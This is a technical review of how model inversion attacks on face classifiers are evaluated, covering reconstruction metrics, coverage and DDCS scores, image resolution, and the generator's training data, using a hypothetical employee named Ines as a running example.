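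Each ranking covers only 14 classifiers, so the individual correlations are imprecise. On CelebA, the 95% interval is roughly 0.36 to 0.92 for PSNR and 0.53 to 0.94 for SemSim. The CelebA results alone can't establish that SemSim is better, but it beats every standard measure on all five datasets, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

It is less clear that SemSim would work on model inversion. A failed gradient inversion usually looks like noise or a smear, and SemSim may mostly have learned to tell legible pictures from illegible ones. When Sun and colleagues tested it on faces, they used a version trained on images from datasets of objects and dogs. A failed model inversion attack with a modern generator gives a sharp, legible portrait of a stranger. Someone would have to test SemSim on such portraits before using it to judge model inversion.

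Sun and colleagues also scored CIFAR-100 reconstructions with ordinary classifiers. On Kendall's correlation, a stricter measure of rank agreement, a classifier with 82% test accuracy reached 0.70, almost the same as SemSim's 0.71 and well above PSNR's 0.47. A classifier with 65% accuracy reached 0.50. These classifiers did much better than evaluation classifiers do on faces from model inversion, perhaps because gradient inversion matches gradients rather than pushing its images towards a high score for a label.

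#### Later practice

Later researchers have more often added new measures than dropped old ones. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) uses SemSim as its main privacy measure for disguised video of factory workers, though Sun and colleagues warn that it may do worse on images unlike its training data. *DRAG* (2025) combines LPIPS and a version of SSIM with distances from DINO, a network that learned general visual features without labels. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) has a multimodal model describe the original and the reconstruction separately, then compares the descriptions. This could work well for a laptop or a chair, but two dark-haired women of fifty would get much the same description. *FedPix* (2026) cites Sun and colleagues but still measures leakage only with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

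### A likeness or a photograph

To use PSNR on a model inversion attack, researchers must first choose which of Ines's twelve badge photographs to compare with the reconstruction, because the attack targeted her class rather than any one photograph. Wen and colleagues report other researchers' objection that model inversion doesn't reconstruct training data in the full sense, since it recovers only a representative image for each class.

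Most attacks are designed to produce only a class-level likeness, so much of the field accepts this description. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they recover individual samples, class prototypes or the overall distribution of the data. For faces, a class-level likeness can be a serious leak by itself, because each class is a person. In a classifier that diagnoses diseases from scans, each class is a disease, and a typical pneumonia scan reveals nothing about any patient, so an attack would harm someone only if it recovered individual samples.

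An attack can recover which handwritten digit an image shows without recovering that particular piece of handwriting. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), an attacker received a limited amount of information about each hidden image of a digit and reconstructed it as a weighted mix of other images. Most of the six reconstructions displayed showed the wrong digit when the attacker had 8 bits of information, and all six showed the right one at 30 bits. But the average error over 100 targets fell only from 0.85 to about 0.62 before levelling off, because none of the images in the mix was close to the hidden one.

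Face embeddings allow a similar comparison. *DiffMI* (2025) reconstructs a face from its embedding, so each attack targets one particular photograph. Its Type I accuracy counts matches with that photograph, and its Type II accuracy counts matches with other photographs of the same person. Type II accuracy is the main result because it better reflects identity leakage. Even a Type I match doesn't show that the photograph itself was recovered, since a good embedding is designed to exclude pose, lighting and background.

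### Average distance and coverage

Wen and colleagues propose two numbers for sample-level recovery. Let $R$ be the set of reconstructions, $D$ the private training set, and $f(x)$ the private image nearest to reconstruction $x$. Then

$$\text{average distance} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d(x, f(x)), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|f(R)|}{|D|}$$

The distance $d$ can be any of the pixel measures. Coverage is the share of private images that are nearest to at least one reconstruction. If an attack produced twelve perfect copies of one of Ines's twelve photographs, its average distance would be zero, but its coverage of her photographs would be 8%.

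They trained target models on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs of the same 1,000 people and had each attack produce as many reconstructions as there were training images. Coverage fell steeply as the training set grew. The fourth column below gives the results for PLGMI, using PSNR to identify the nearest photograph. The third and fifth columns are derived from the experiment's design and the published coverage.

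| Training images | Photographs per person | Lowest possible coverage | PLGMI coverage | Photographs covered per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 50% | 56.1% | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 20% | 31.6% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 20.6% | 2.1 |
| 15,000 | 15 | 6.7% | 16.4% | 2.5 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 5% | 13.5% | 2.7 |

The experiment's design guarantees the 100% in the first row. Wen and colleagues looked for the nearest photograph only among those of the same person, and with 1,000 balanced images each person has only one. Any picture for Ines's class therefore "covers" her only photograph. Fredrikson and colleagues' early attack also gets 100%, although its pictures resemble noise. The formal definition requires searching the whole private set, which could have given lower coverage at 1,000 images.

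For the same reason, coverage can't fall below one photograph per person, which is 5% at 20,000 images. Much of the drop therefore comes from dividing by more photographs per person. The number covered per person rises from 1 to 2.7.

The rest of the drop is evidence about the attack. If each of the 20 reconstructions of a person were matched at random to one of that person's 20 photographs, coverage would be about 64%. PLGMI's coverage is 13.5%, so its reconstructions of each person are nearest to only two or three photographs. This supports the view that the attack produces variations on one general likeness. It may also partly reflect the measure, since a frontal, evenly lit photograph is likely to be nearest to many different pictures under PSNR. The attack from *The Secret Revealer* reaches 32.2% at 20,000, so variety differs a good deal between attacks.

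Coverage doesn't limit how far away the nearest photograph may be, so a covered photograph isn't necessarily a recovered one. At 20,000 images, PLGMI's average squared error was 0.074, or a typical difference of 27% of the full brightness range at each pixel, which is far more than near copies would show.

The average distance also isn't comparable across training sets of different sizes. PLGMI's error falls from 0.122 at 1,000 images to 0.074 at 20,000, but this doesn't show that the larger training set leaked more, because the error of the noise-like attack also falls, from 0.163 to 0.126. The nearest of 20 photographs is bound to be closer than a single one would be on average. This effect may explain part of the disagreement with GPT-4o, which most often judged that the smallest training set gave the best likeness.

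Coverage also depends on how many images the attack produces. Wen and colleagues used DeepInversion to generate up to 40,000 reconstructions of a training set of 20,000 images, and coverage rose considerably while image quality hardly changed. Comparisons of coverage therefore need to use a fixed number of reconstructions, as their definition of coverage requires.

### The Diversity and Distance Composite Score

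Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, combine closeness and coverage in one number, the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS). The calculation assigns each reconstruction to its nearest private image and records the distance. An image with no reconstruction assigned to it contributes zero. Every other image contributes more the closer its reconstructions are. In the version that counts only the closest one,

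$$\text{DDCS}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i:\,S_i \neq \emptyset}\frac{1}{\min(S_i) + c}$$

where $S_i$ is the set of distances recorded for private image $i$ and $c$ is a constant that stops the fraction from growing without limit. A second version uses the average of $S_i$.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on simulated attacks whose outputs were real training photographs. When they included more of each person's photographs, DDCS rose, while attack accuracy stayed near 100%. When they added duplicates to a complete set, FID got worse even though no photograph was missing, and DDCS stayed stable. FID changed by only about two points at most, while the real attacks they compared had FIDs from 44 to 79.

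The choice of $c$ matters more than it may seem. Consider three attacks on Ines's twelve photographs.

| Result of the attack | DDCS with $c = 0$ | DDCS with $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph at distance 0.05, almost a copy | 1.67 | 0.08 |
| Three photographs at distance 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Six photographs at distance 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Of the three, only the near copy clearly amounts to sample-level recovery. It ranks first by a wide margin with one value of the constant $c$ and last with the other. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 1 for the artificial attacks, but the scores in their main comparison are too high for that value, so they evidently used a smaller one there.

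That comparison used 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people from the UMDFaces collection. The attack by Struppek and colleagues had an attack accuracy of 97.67% and a DDCS of 0.52 against a VGG16 network. Li and colleagues added a second generator, trained with help from the target model, to make the results more varied. Accuracy stayed at 97.67% and FID barely moved, from 48.4 to 47.6, but DDCS rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

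A third attack, whose generator was trained on an objective from Chen and colleagues, scored 0.43 on DDCS despite an accuracy of only 49.64%. DDCS is evidently not very sensitive to whether the images show the right person. As Li and colleagues describe it, the procedure searches all the private images, so a failed reconstruction of Ines can count as a match for one of her colleagues.

They also find that most private photographs have no reconstruction assigned to them, and suggest that owners could use the score to find and protect the vulnerable ones. But an unassigned photograph isn't necessarily safe. If an attack makes 20 images of someone with 51 photographs, at least 31 of the photographs must go unmatched unless another person's images are assigned to them. A match doesn't show that a photograph was recovered either, because the average distance for matched photographs was around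 0.5, well above the 0 that a copy would score.

### Which claim each measure can support

| Measure | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| MSE, PSNR, SSIM | sample-level recovery, if the two pictures line up and the score is very good |
| LPIPS | sample-level recovery, with more tolerance for small shifts |
| SemSim | whether people can recognise a known original in its reconstruction |
| Feature distance to the class average | class-level likeness |
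| Feature distance to the nearest private photograph | mostly class-level likeness |
| Face embedding distance | class-level likeness |
| FID | realism and variety of the whole set |
| Coverage | how widely the reconstructions spread over the private photographs |
| DDCS | spread and closeness together, with the balance set by $c$ |

A reconstruction may be close to a training photograph because the attack recovered that photograph, or because it produced a good likeness that happens to fall near it. Photographs not used to train the target model would help distinguish these cases. A researcher could randomly split each person's photographs in half, train the target model on one half, and hold out the other. After the attack, the researcher would find the photograph nearest to each reconstruction across both halves.

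If the attack recovers only how people look in general, the photograph nearest to each reconstruction should come from the training half about as often as from the other half. With one reconstruction for each of 1,000 people, chance alone would give between about 470 and 530 from the training half. A count of 700 would mean the reconstructions contain something specific to the training photographs. If the likenesses are good but the count stays near 500, the attack has recovered people's general appearance but not particular photographs. Near-duplicates, such as frames from the same photo session, have to stay in the same half, or a reconstruction that copies a training photograph could appear to match either half.

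## How image resolution changes the verdict

Most model inversion experiments on faces fall into two groups by image size. Older experiments use 64 × 64 pixel images. Newer ones give the target model 224 × 224 pixel images and produce 1024 × 1024 portraits. A judge may answer differently at different sizes, so an 80% success rate in one group may not be comparable to 80% in the other.

### Two sizes of experiment

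Zhang and colleagues cropped CelebA photographs around the face, which removed most of the background, and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues did the same. Seven of the twelve attacks in the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues were built for that size. Three, including the attack by Struppek and colleagues, were built for 224 × 224, and the other two for sizes in between.

The size also changes several times within a single experiment.

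| Stage | Small-image experiments | Large-image experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that train the target model | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
| Generator's output | 64 × 64 | 1024 × 1024 |
| Input to the target model | 64 × 64 | central 800 × 800, shrunk to 224 × 224 |
| Input to the evaluation classifier | 112 × 112 | 299 × 299 |

In the small-image experiments, the researchers must enlarge each reconstruction before the evaluation classifier can score it. The classifier that Qiu and colleagues used for FaceScrub correctly identified 99.3% of real photographs, but those photographs were prepared at 112 pixels and had detail that an enlarged 64-pixel image lacks. In the large-image experiments, the evaluation classifier receives about 1.8 times as many pixels as the target model, so its verdict can depend on details that never reached the target model.

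Printing a figure adds another resizing step. Some software enlarges a small picture into visible squares, and some smooths it. The choice affects how easily people recognise a face. Harmon and Julesz found in *Masking in Visual Recognition* (1973) that the edges of the squares interfere with recognition, and that blurring them makes the face easier to recognise even though it adds no information.

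A mismatch in size can also weaken the attack itself. Struppek and colleagues shrank their generated faces to 168 pixels instead of 224 before passing them to the target model, and attack accuracy fell from 94.0% to 81.0%. They suspect the smaller images lacked detail, but accuracy also fell, to 88.7%, at 299 pixels, which keeps more detail than 224. At least part of the drop probably comes from giving the target model images at a scale it wasn't trained on.

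### Many faces fit one coarse image

Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels by replacing each 4 × 4 block with its average. Many different blocks have the same average. If 4 of the 16 pixels are dark (0.1) and the rest are light (0.7), the average is 0.55, the same as for a patch of skin where every pixel is 0.55. The first block could be part of the thin frame of Ines's glasses, and the second could be a faint shadow under her eye.

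More generally, let $S$ be the shrinking step, $x$ a sharp image and $n$ any pattern that averages zero within every block. Then

$$S(x + n) = S(x) + S(n) = S(x)$$

so adding the pattern leaves the small image exactly as it was. Most such patterns would look like noise on a face, but some change the shape of an eyelid or the corner of a mouth.

Low resolution makes it harder to tell similar faces apart. Suppose Ines's pupils are 63 millimetres apart, about average for an adult, and 24 pixels apart in the small picture. Each pixel then covers roughly 2.6 millimetres of her face. If another woman's nose is 2 millimetres wider, the difference appears only as a slight change of shade along its edge. In a 224-pixel picture with the same framing, each pixel covers about 0.75 millimetres, and the difference is nearly three pixels wide.

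*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) uses this ambiguity to enlarge photographs. Earlier methods minimized average pixel error, which favors a blurred average. PULSE searches a generator's latent codes for a sharp face that matches the small picture when shrunk. It can enlarge a 16 × 16 pixel image to 1024 × 1024, producing 4,096 pixels for each original one.

Soon after PULSE was released, people gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back a white man's face. Such a result can still pass the method's own test, which only requires that the face closely match the input when shrunk to the same size. Many faces can meet that requirement, and the generator and the starting point of the search determine which one PULSE produces. The researchers warn in a note published with the code that it makes "imaginary faces of people who do not exist" and can't recover the original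 person. They also added a discussion of bias to the paper.

The same warning applies to sharpening a 64-pixel reconstruction with a face-enhancing program. The enlarged portrait of Ines may look much more convincing, but all the new detail comes from the program, which is a second generator.

*The Secret Revealer* includes a test of this kind, in which Zhang and colleagues started from blurred private photographs. Without the target model, their generator produced realistic faces, but the evaluation classifier assigned only 6% of them to the right person. With the target model, it assigned 43% to 51% correctly. Pixel by pixel, the two sets of faces were almost equally close to the originals, with a PSNR of 20.8 decibels without the target model and about 22.0 with it. A blurred photograph could therefore match many people, and in this test the target model supplied some of the missing information.

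### Coarse faces of friends and strangers

People can recognise someone they know even from a coarse image. *Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces blurred to the equivalent of 7 × 10 pixels. Beyond 19 × 27 pixels, more detail hardly improved recognition. A 64-pixel reconstruction has a higher resolution than either.

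In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999) showed viewers security camera clips, then asked them to pick out the people they had seen from good photographs. Viewers who knew the people did very well, but those who didn't did poorly, as did police officers with experience of identifying people.

If the attack has captured Ines's general appearance, 64 pixels could be plenty for her colleagues to recognise her. A rater who has never met her has much less information to judge by. But recognising a friend in a blurred photograph is easier than noticing that a blurred face belongs to someone who only resembles her. Ines's colleagues might mistake a lookalike for her more often when the pictures are small, and the only way to measure how often is to test them with decoys of the same size.

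### Detail that the target model never received

A large portrait can contain detail that the target model never receives. In a 1024 × 1024 reconstruction by Struppek and colleagues, about 39% of the pixels lie outside the central crop and never reach the model. Shrinking the crop to 224 × 224 then turns about every 13 pixels into one. The model therefore receives about one pixel for every 21 in the portrait.

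Suppose the portrait of Ines has a small mole on the cheek, four pixels wide. Once the image is shrunk for the target model, the mole is about one pixel wide and may have almost no effect on the score. If the generator added the mole by chance, the attack is unlikely to remove it. A reader will notice it, though, and may take it for a private detail that only her photographs could have revealed.

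Some of the finest detail is unrelated to the target model. StyleGAN generators use random noise to place individual hairs, freckles and pores. The attack adjusts the latent code but not this noise, so the stolen weights cannot influence where a particular hair falls.

Other details may be correct without being evidence of a leak. If the target model has learned that Ines is about fifty, the generator will probably add lines around her eyes, because many people of that age in its training photographs have them. She may well have such lines, but the leaked information is still only her approximate age.

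Two results suggest that standard scores barely reflect the extra sharpness. When Struppek and colleagues used a 256 × 256-pixel generator, their attack on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub still had an accuracy of 88.5%. Ho and colleagues measured 91.4% for the same attack on the same type of network with the 1024-pixel generator. (The smaller generator had also trained on more tightly cropped faces, so size wasn't the only difference.) In the test with 168-pixel inputs, the attack's portraits showed the right person less often but were about as realistic as before, with the Fréchet Inception Distance changing only from 46.3 to 46.0.

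Sharpness can also count against a reconstruction if the judge is allowed to reject it, because a sharper image can reveal features that don't match the real person's, such as the shape of the nose. At 64 pixels, the judge might miss the same mismatch and accept the image. So we can't tell in advance whether larger images will raise or lower the acceptance rate.

### The gap in Gemini's verdicts

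Gemini accepts far more of the small reconstructions than of the large ones. The table groups Ho and colleagues' three-run averages for undefended face recognition models, excluding the setup with the MetFaces generator.

| Image size and private dataset | Generator trained on | Setups | Range accepted | Average accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, CelebA | CelebA | 7 | 66–81% | 74% |
| Small, CelebA | FFHQ | 7 | 36–56% | 44% |
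| Large, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 6 | 27–34% | 30% |

The first two rows use the same attacks, target models and image size, but differ by 30 points because of the generator's training data. If that effect is about the same for large images, which none of these setups tests, it accounts for roughly two thirds of the 44-point gap between the first and last rows. That gap alone is therefore not enough to conclude that small images leak more, or that Gemini is too lenient with them.

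The remaining 14 points could have several causes other than resolution, including the choice of attack. In the small-image setups, Gemini's acceptance rate was about 12 points higher for reconstructions from the improved attack by Nguyen and colleagues than for those from the attack by Chen and colleagues, regardless of the generator. The large-image setups use neither attack.

The private dataset differs too, and its effect is hard to predict. Gemini wrongly matches real strangers more often on CelebA than on FaceScrub, which would raise the small-image figures a little. But CelebA seems harder to attack. With the same large-image attack, Smith and colleagues got an attack accuracy of 82.3% on FaceScrub but only 45.9% on CelebA. If Gemini's verdicts followed the same pattern, the difference in dataset would hide part of an effect of resolution.

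Another result makes it hard to treat these percentages as measures of leaked information. Gemini accepted 72.9% of the CelebA reconstructions from the label-only attack BREP-MI, but about 30% or less of the large reconstructions from Struppek and colleagues' white-box attack. A label-only attacker has much less access to the model, so it is unlikely to have learned more than twice as much. The generator, the dataset or the image size must strongly affect the figures.

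### The closest existing comparison

Qiu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of resolution because they ran each attack at both sizes, with FaceScrub as the private dataset and FFHQ as the auxiliary dataset. Four of their results show how much the effect varies.

| Attack | Built for | Accuracy at 64 | Accuracy at 224 | FaceNet distance at 64 | FaceNet distance at 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
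| PLGMI | 64 | 99.8% | 92.6% | 0.486 | 0.730 |
| LOKT | 128 | 83.4% | 32.8% | 0.694 | 1.122 |
| C2FMI | 160 | 26.3% | 41.4% | 1.011 | 1.592 |
| Struppek and colleagues | 224 | 84.4% | 91.3% | 0.657 | 0.774 |

Of the twelve attacks compared, six were more accurate on larger images and six were less accurate. All five attacks built for 160 pixels or more did better at 224, while six of the seven built for smaller images did worse. Two of the twelve changes are within the error bars. To run the older attacks on large images, Qiu and colleagues had to extend generators that other researchers had designed for 64 pixels. The results therefore partly measure how well each attack works at a size it wasn't built for.

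The FaceNet distances, however, are larger at 224 pixels for eleven of the twelve attacks, including several whose accuracy rose. The 224-pixel reconstructions may be poorer likenesses, or the difference may be a side effect of blur, since two small pictures may get similar vectors partly because both lack the same detail.

The target model and the evaluation classifier also changed with the image size. The small-image target model correctly classified 98.2% of real photographs, and the large-image model 92.2%. In the same benchmark, most attacks did better against more accurate target models, so this difference may have helped the attacks on small images.

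### Isolating the effect of size

To measure how resolution affects the judge, researchers should vary only the resolution of the same faces. They could take one reconstruction for each of 300 people from a large-image attack and add the decoys and real photographs that any sound rating study includes. They would then crop every image the same way and make versions of each at 32, 64, 112, 224 and 800 pixels.

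Researchers should reduce the reference photographs to the same resolution as the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is 64 pixels wide and the photographs beside it are 800, a judge may reject it just because it looks blurred. The researchers should then enlarge all the images to the same display size with the same simple smoothing method, never with a face-enhancing program. A human rater should see each person at only one resolution, since someone who has seen the sharp version may remember it.

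The difference between the yes-rates for reconstructions and decoys at each size is the useful result. Suppose going from 224 to 64 pixels raises the yes-rate for reconstructions from 30% to 45%. If the rate for decoys also rises, from 10% to 25%, the judge has become more lenient. If it stays at 10%, the smaller size has helped the judge look past flaws in the rendering and recognise the person. The real photographs show how much lost detail alone reduces recognition.

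A fairly small study would be informative because every face appears at every size. If shrinking the images changed 20% of the verdicts from no to yes and 10% from yes to no, 300 people would be enough to measure the net change of 10 percentage points to within about six points.

Ho and colleagues have published their reconstructions. At the price they paid per query, running the test with Gemini on all 4,240 images from one FaceScrub setup at five sizes, along with as many decoys, would cost about $12.

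This experiment would show how image size affects the judge, but not whether a model trained on larger photographs leaks more. To test that, researchers would have to train the same type of network on the same photographs at 64 and at 224 pixels, then attack both with the same generator, shrinking its output to fit each network. They should then judge all the reconstructions at 64 pixels, so that sharper pictures don't make the model trained on larger photographs appear to leak more.

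## How the generator's training data shapes the result

Changing only the generator's training images can change how successful an attack looks, as the 30-point gap between the two groups of small-image setups showed. The target models stayed the same, so they held the same amount of information about the people in their private training sets.

### Faces the generator can't make

A StyleGAN generator turns a latent code of 512 numbers into a picture with more than three million pixel values. It can produce only a tiny share of all possible pictures, and the auxiliary dataset largely determines which ones. A generator trained on ordinary portraits can produce most combinations of common features, but it rarely produces unusual faces and may be unable to produce a feature that none of its training pictures contained.

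Suppose Boris, one of Ines's colleagues, has a dark birthmark across his left cheek, and nobody in the auxiliary dataset has anything like it. The door-entry classifier may rely heavily on the birthmark, because no other employee has one. The generator can't reproduce it, but it can darken the cheek in other ways, with a shadow, a beard or a lock of hair. The search will probably settle on one of these, and the target model may give the result a score near 1.0, even though Boris's colleagues wouldn't recognize him in it.

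An experimenter can test whether the generator is able to produce the face of a person in the private training data by searching for the latent code whose image comes closest to one of that person's photographs. The result gives a rough ceiling on what any attack with that generator could achieve, though the search isn't itself an attack because it uses the private data. The search has to use the same kind of code as the attack, because a search with more freedom inside a large generator can find a close match for almost any picture.

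### The directions an attack can take

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this restriction affects each step of an attack. A picture with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. The pictures that a generator can make form a surface in that space, called a manifold, which has far fewer dimensions. Its dimension $k$ is the number of values in the latent code. A tiny change to the code can move a picture only along this surface, and the directions available at a given point make up the tangent space there.

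Let $J$ be the table of numbers (the Jacobian) whose columns show how the picture changes when each latent number changes slightly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the latent code is $J^\top g$. If the attack takes a step of size $\eta$ against it, the picture changes by approximately

$$-\eta \, J J^\top g$$

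This is always a combination of the columns of $J$, so the picture stays on the surface. Any part of the gradient $g$ at right angles to all the columns disappears, because $J^\top$ turns it into zero. This includes the part that would draw Boris's birthmark.

The restriction can also add features, such as the lines around Ines's eyes in the previous section. Suppose grey hair nearly always comes with such lines in the auxiliary dataset, so the generator can only change the two together, with 0.6 units of lines for every 0.8 units of grey. Suppose also that the door-entry classifier's score for Ines depends on the grey fringe alone. The gradient is then $(1, 0)$, and its projection onto the one available direction is

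$$\big[(1, 0)\cdot(0.8, 0.6)\big]\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0.64,\ 0.48)$$

The attack adds lines around her eyes, although they make no difference to the target model's score.

Even among the available directions, the generator favors some over others. If a small change to the code alters the hair ten times as much as it alters the nose, an equally strong gradient for each moves the hair a hundred times as far, because $J$ appears twice in the formula. (Optimisers such as Adam, which many attacks use, rescale the steps and so change this ratio.)

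Peng and colleagues measure how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space with an alignment score,

$$\cos\phi = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $P$ projects onto the tangent space. A score of 1 means that the generator can follow the gradient completely. A random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.058 for StyleGAN at the target model's resolution and 0.090 for a small generator at 64 × 64 pixels. The gradients of ordinary target models scored only slightly higher. At a score of 0.1, the generator would keep 1% of the gradient's squared length and discard the rest.

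Peng and colleagues treat the discarded part of the gradients as noise. Most of it probably is, since the gradients look like static when displayed as images, but for Boris it would include the most useful thing the classifier had learned about him.

They also propose that a model is easier to attack when its gradients align better with the generator's surface. To test this, they fine-tuned a face classifier to raise its alignment score on the training photographs. As the score rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, even though the classifier had become less accurate on real photographs. At 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 69.7%, which they attribute to a further loss of test accuracy. This is weak support for their proposal, because the gain was only about three points and came from a single attack on each model.

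A second experiment had a larger effect. At each step, the attack averaged the gradients from 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the picture. This raised the accuracy of Struppek and colleagues' attack against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub from 81.5% to 93.8%. The averaging improves alignment, but it may also help by removing patterns that raise the score only in one exact position.

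This account depends on the surface of images the generator can produce lying close to the surface of the private photographs. Smith and colleagues call the two surfaces "hopefully similar". Some attacks try to bring them closer. PPDG, an attack studied by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tunes the generator on images the attack has produced, which shifts the generator's range towards the target people. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's intermediate features and can reach pictures that no latent code produces.

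### CelebA or FFHQ

The cleanest comparisons change only the auxiliary dataset and keep the same private people, target model and attack. The small-image setups of Ho and colleagues form seven such pairs. In each pair, one setup uses a generator trained on 30,000 CelebA pictures of other people, and the other uses a generator trained on FFHQ.

With PLGMI against a VGG16 network, Gemini accepted 73.73% of the reconstructions from the CelebA generator and 48.47% of those from the FFHQ generator. With KEDMI, the attack by Chen and colleagues, against the 152-layer face network IR152, the rate fell from 66.73% to 37.67%. Crowd workers judged the same setups in Ho and colleagues' earlier study, and their acceptance rates fell less, from 75.53% to 69.40% for PLGMI and from 73.93% to 63.73% for KEDMI.

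The table gives all seven pairs, with the CelebA generator's result first. Gemini's figures are averages of three runs, so they differ slightly from the single-run figures above. LOMMA is the improved attack by Nguyen and colleagues.

| Attack and target model | Gemini | Crowd workers | Evaluation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLGMI, VGG16 | 73.5% → 48.6% | 75.5% → 69.4% | 98.7% → 88.7% |
| LOMMA, IR152 | 79.0% → 45.6% | 78.8% → 66.1% | 92.0% → 77.7% |
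| LOMMA, FaceNet | 79.8% → 45.5% | 75.9% → 68.9% | 90.4% → 72.1% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | 80.7% → 56.1% | 72.4% → 65.7% | 90.1% → 63.1% |
| KEDMI, IR152 | 67.2% → 37.0% | 73.9% → 63.7% | 79.3% → 52.2% |
| KEDMI, FaceNet | 66.2% → 36.0% | 73.0% → 53.7% | 80.5% → 54.6% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | 69.4% → 38.9% | 77.9% → 67.3% | 73.1% → 42.5% |
| Average fall | 30 points | 10 points | 22 points |

All three judges accepted fewer of the FFHQ reconstructions in every pair, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain, because a lenient judge makes any difference look smaller. Under the earlier formula, the yes-rate falls by $h - d$ times the fall in the true share, where $h - d$ is the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for true likenesses and wrong faces. With Gemini's pooled acceptance rates on reconstructions (95% for true likenesses and 23% for wrong faces),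 a true fall of 41 points would appear as 30. For raters who accept 90% of true likenesses and 60% of wrong faces, it would appear as 12. The crowd's small fall and Gemini's large one could therefore result from the same change in the true share.

The drop in the evaluation classifier's score may come partly from the classifier itself, since it was trained on CelebA photographs and may do worse on faces in a different style. It rejected 0.88% of the PLGMI images that crowd workers had accepted when the generator was trained on CelebA, and 11.91% when the generator was trained on FFHQ.

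FFHQ did worse than the CelebA auxiliary set, even though it has more than twice as many pictures and covers a wide range of ages and backgrounds. Similarity to the private photographs evidently mattered more here than quantity. But another collection of celebrities isn't necessarily a good substitute. When Peng and colleagues ran PLGMI against a model trained on CelebA, attack accuracy was 88.7% with FFHQ as auxiliary data and only 32.1% with FaceScrub. FaceScrub covers just 530 people, which may give a generator too little variety.

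Someone who had stolen the door-entry model could easily download FFHQ but would be unlikely to find 30,000 portraits by the firm's badge photographer. The CelebA results therefore apply to an unusually well-equipped attacker. Wen and colleagues put both generators in the same category in their classification of attackers.

### A generator trained on artworks

MetFaces is a harder test because its 1,336 faces come from works of art. Qiu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA at 224 × 224 pixels, first with FFHQ as the auxiliary dataset and then with MetFaces.

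| Attack | Accuracy, FFHQ | Accuracy, MetFaces | FaceNet distance, FFHQ | FaceNet distance, MetFaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA with the attack from *The Secret Revealer* | 66.4% | 6.1% | 0.938 | 1.370 |
| PLGMI | 95.3% | 12.6% | 0.726 | 1.126 |
| Struppek and colleagues | 93.6% | 46.3% | 0.711 | 1.074 |
| IF-GMI | 98.6% | 93.4% | 0.614 | 0.768 |

The lower three attacks in the table are within about five points of each other with FFHQ, but up to 81 points apart with MetFaces. A ranking of attacks can therefore depend heavily on the auxiliary dataset.

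PLGMI trains its own generator, and 1,336 pictures are very few for that. The other two attacks in this group use a ready-made StyleGAN. Nvidia made the MetFaces version by continuing to train a generator already trained on FFHQ. IF-GMI may do so well because its changes to the intermediate features bring back photographic faces that the latent codes no longer produce. A generator trained only on artworks would make a fairer test.

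Ho and colleagues ran IF-GMI with both generators against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. With the FFHQ generator, the evaluation classifier accepted about 96% of the reconstructions, crowd workers 77% and Gemini 34%. With the MetFaces generator, the classifier accepted about 72%, crowd workers 62.14% and Gemini 1.56%.

Lenient crowd workers could explain much of the gap between the crowd's figure and Gemini's. If Gemini's figure were right, workers would have to accept about 62% of wrong faces to produce the crowd's figure, which is plausible. The crowd's rates for all the undefended face setups in this section lie between 54% and 79%, whereas Gemini's range from 2% to 81%. The workers even accepted the artwork reconstructions more often than the FFHQ reconstructions that KEDMI produced against FaceNet, of which Gemini accepted 36%. Their answers may depend mostly on whether the face has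 roughly the right age and sex.

Gemini may also be rejecting faces because they look painted. Its instructions don't list brushstrokes or cracked varnish among the acceptable differences. A good painted portrait can be recognisable, so a "no" doesn't prove that the likeness is missing. To test this, researchers could convert real photographs of the target people, and of similar-looking strangers, into the same painted style and show them to all three judges. If Gemini rejected the converted photographs of the right people, its 1.56% would be largely due to style.

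The evaluation classifier can't reject a picture outright, whatever its style. IF-GMI's extra freedom could also make it easier to add patterns that raise a score without improving the likeness. However, the table's FaceNet distance for IF-GMI with MetFaces is close to that for Struppek and colleagues' attack with FFHQ, and neither attack used FaceNet. That makes Gemini's figure look too low, though the FaceNet result comes from a different target model and private dataset. The crowd's 62.14% is probably too high, and the range between the two figures is too wide to be useful.

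### Whether the same people are in both datasets

If the generator had trained on photographs of the target people, a good likeness would be much weaker evidence of a leak. Papers on model inversion usually say this can't happen. Peng and colleagues assume that the generator's training data and the target model's training data have no labels in common, Qiu and colleagues require the same, and Ho and colleagues describe their datasets as having "no class intersection".

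Splitting CelebA by identity is a real safeguard, because each picture's identity label lets researchers put all the pictures of one person on the same side of the split. The two sides still have a lot in common, including the cropping, the style of press photography and the kinds of people who become celebrities.

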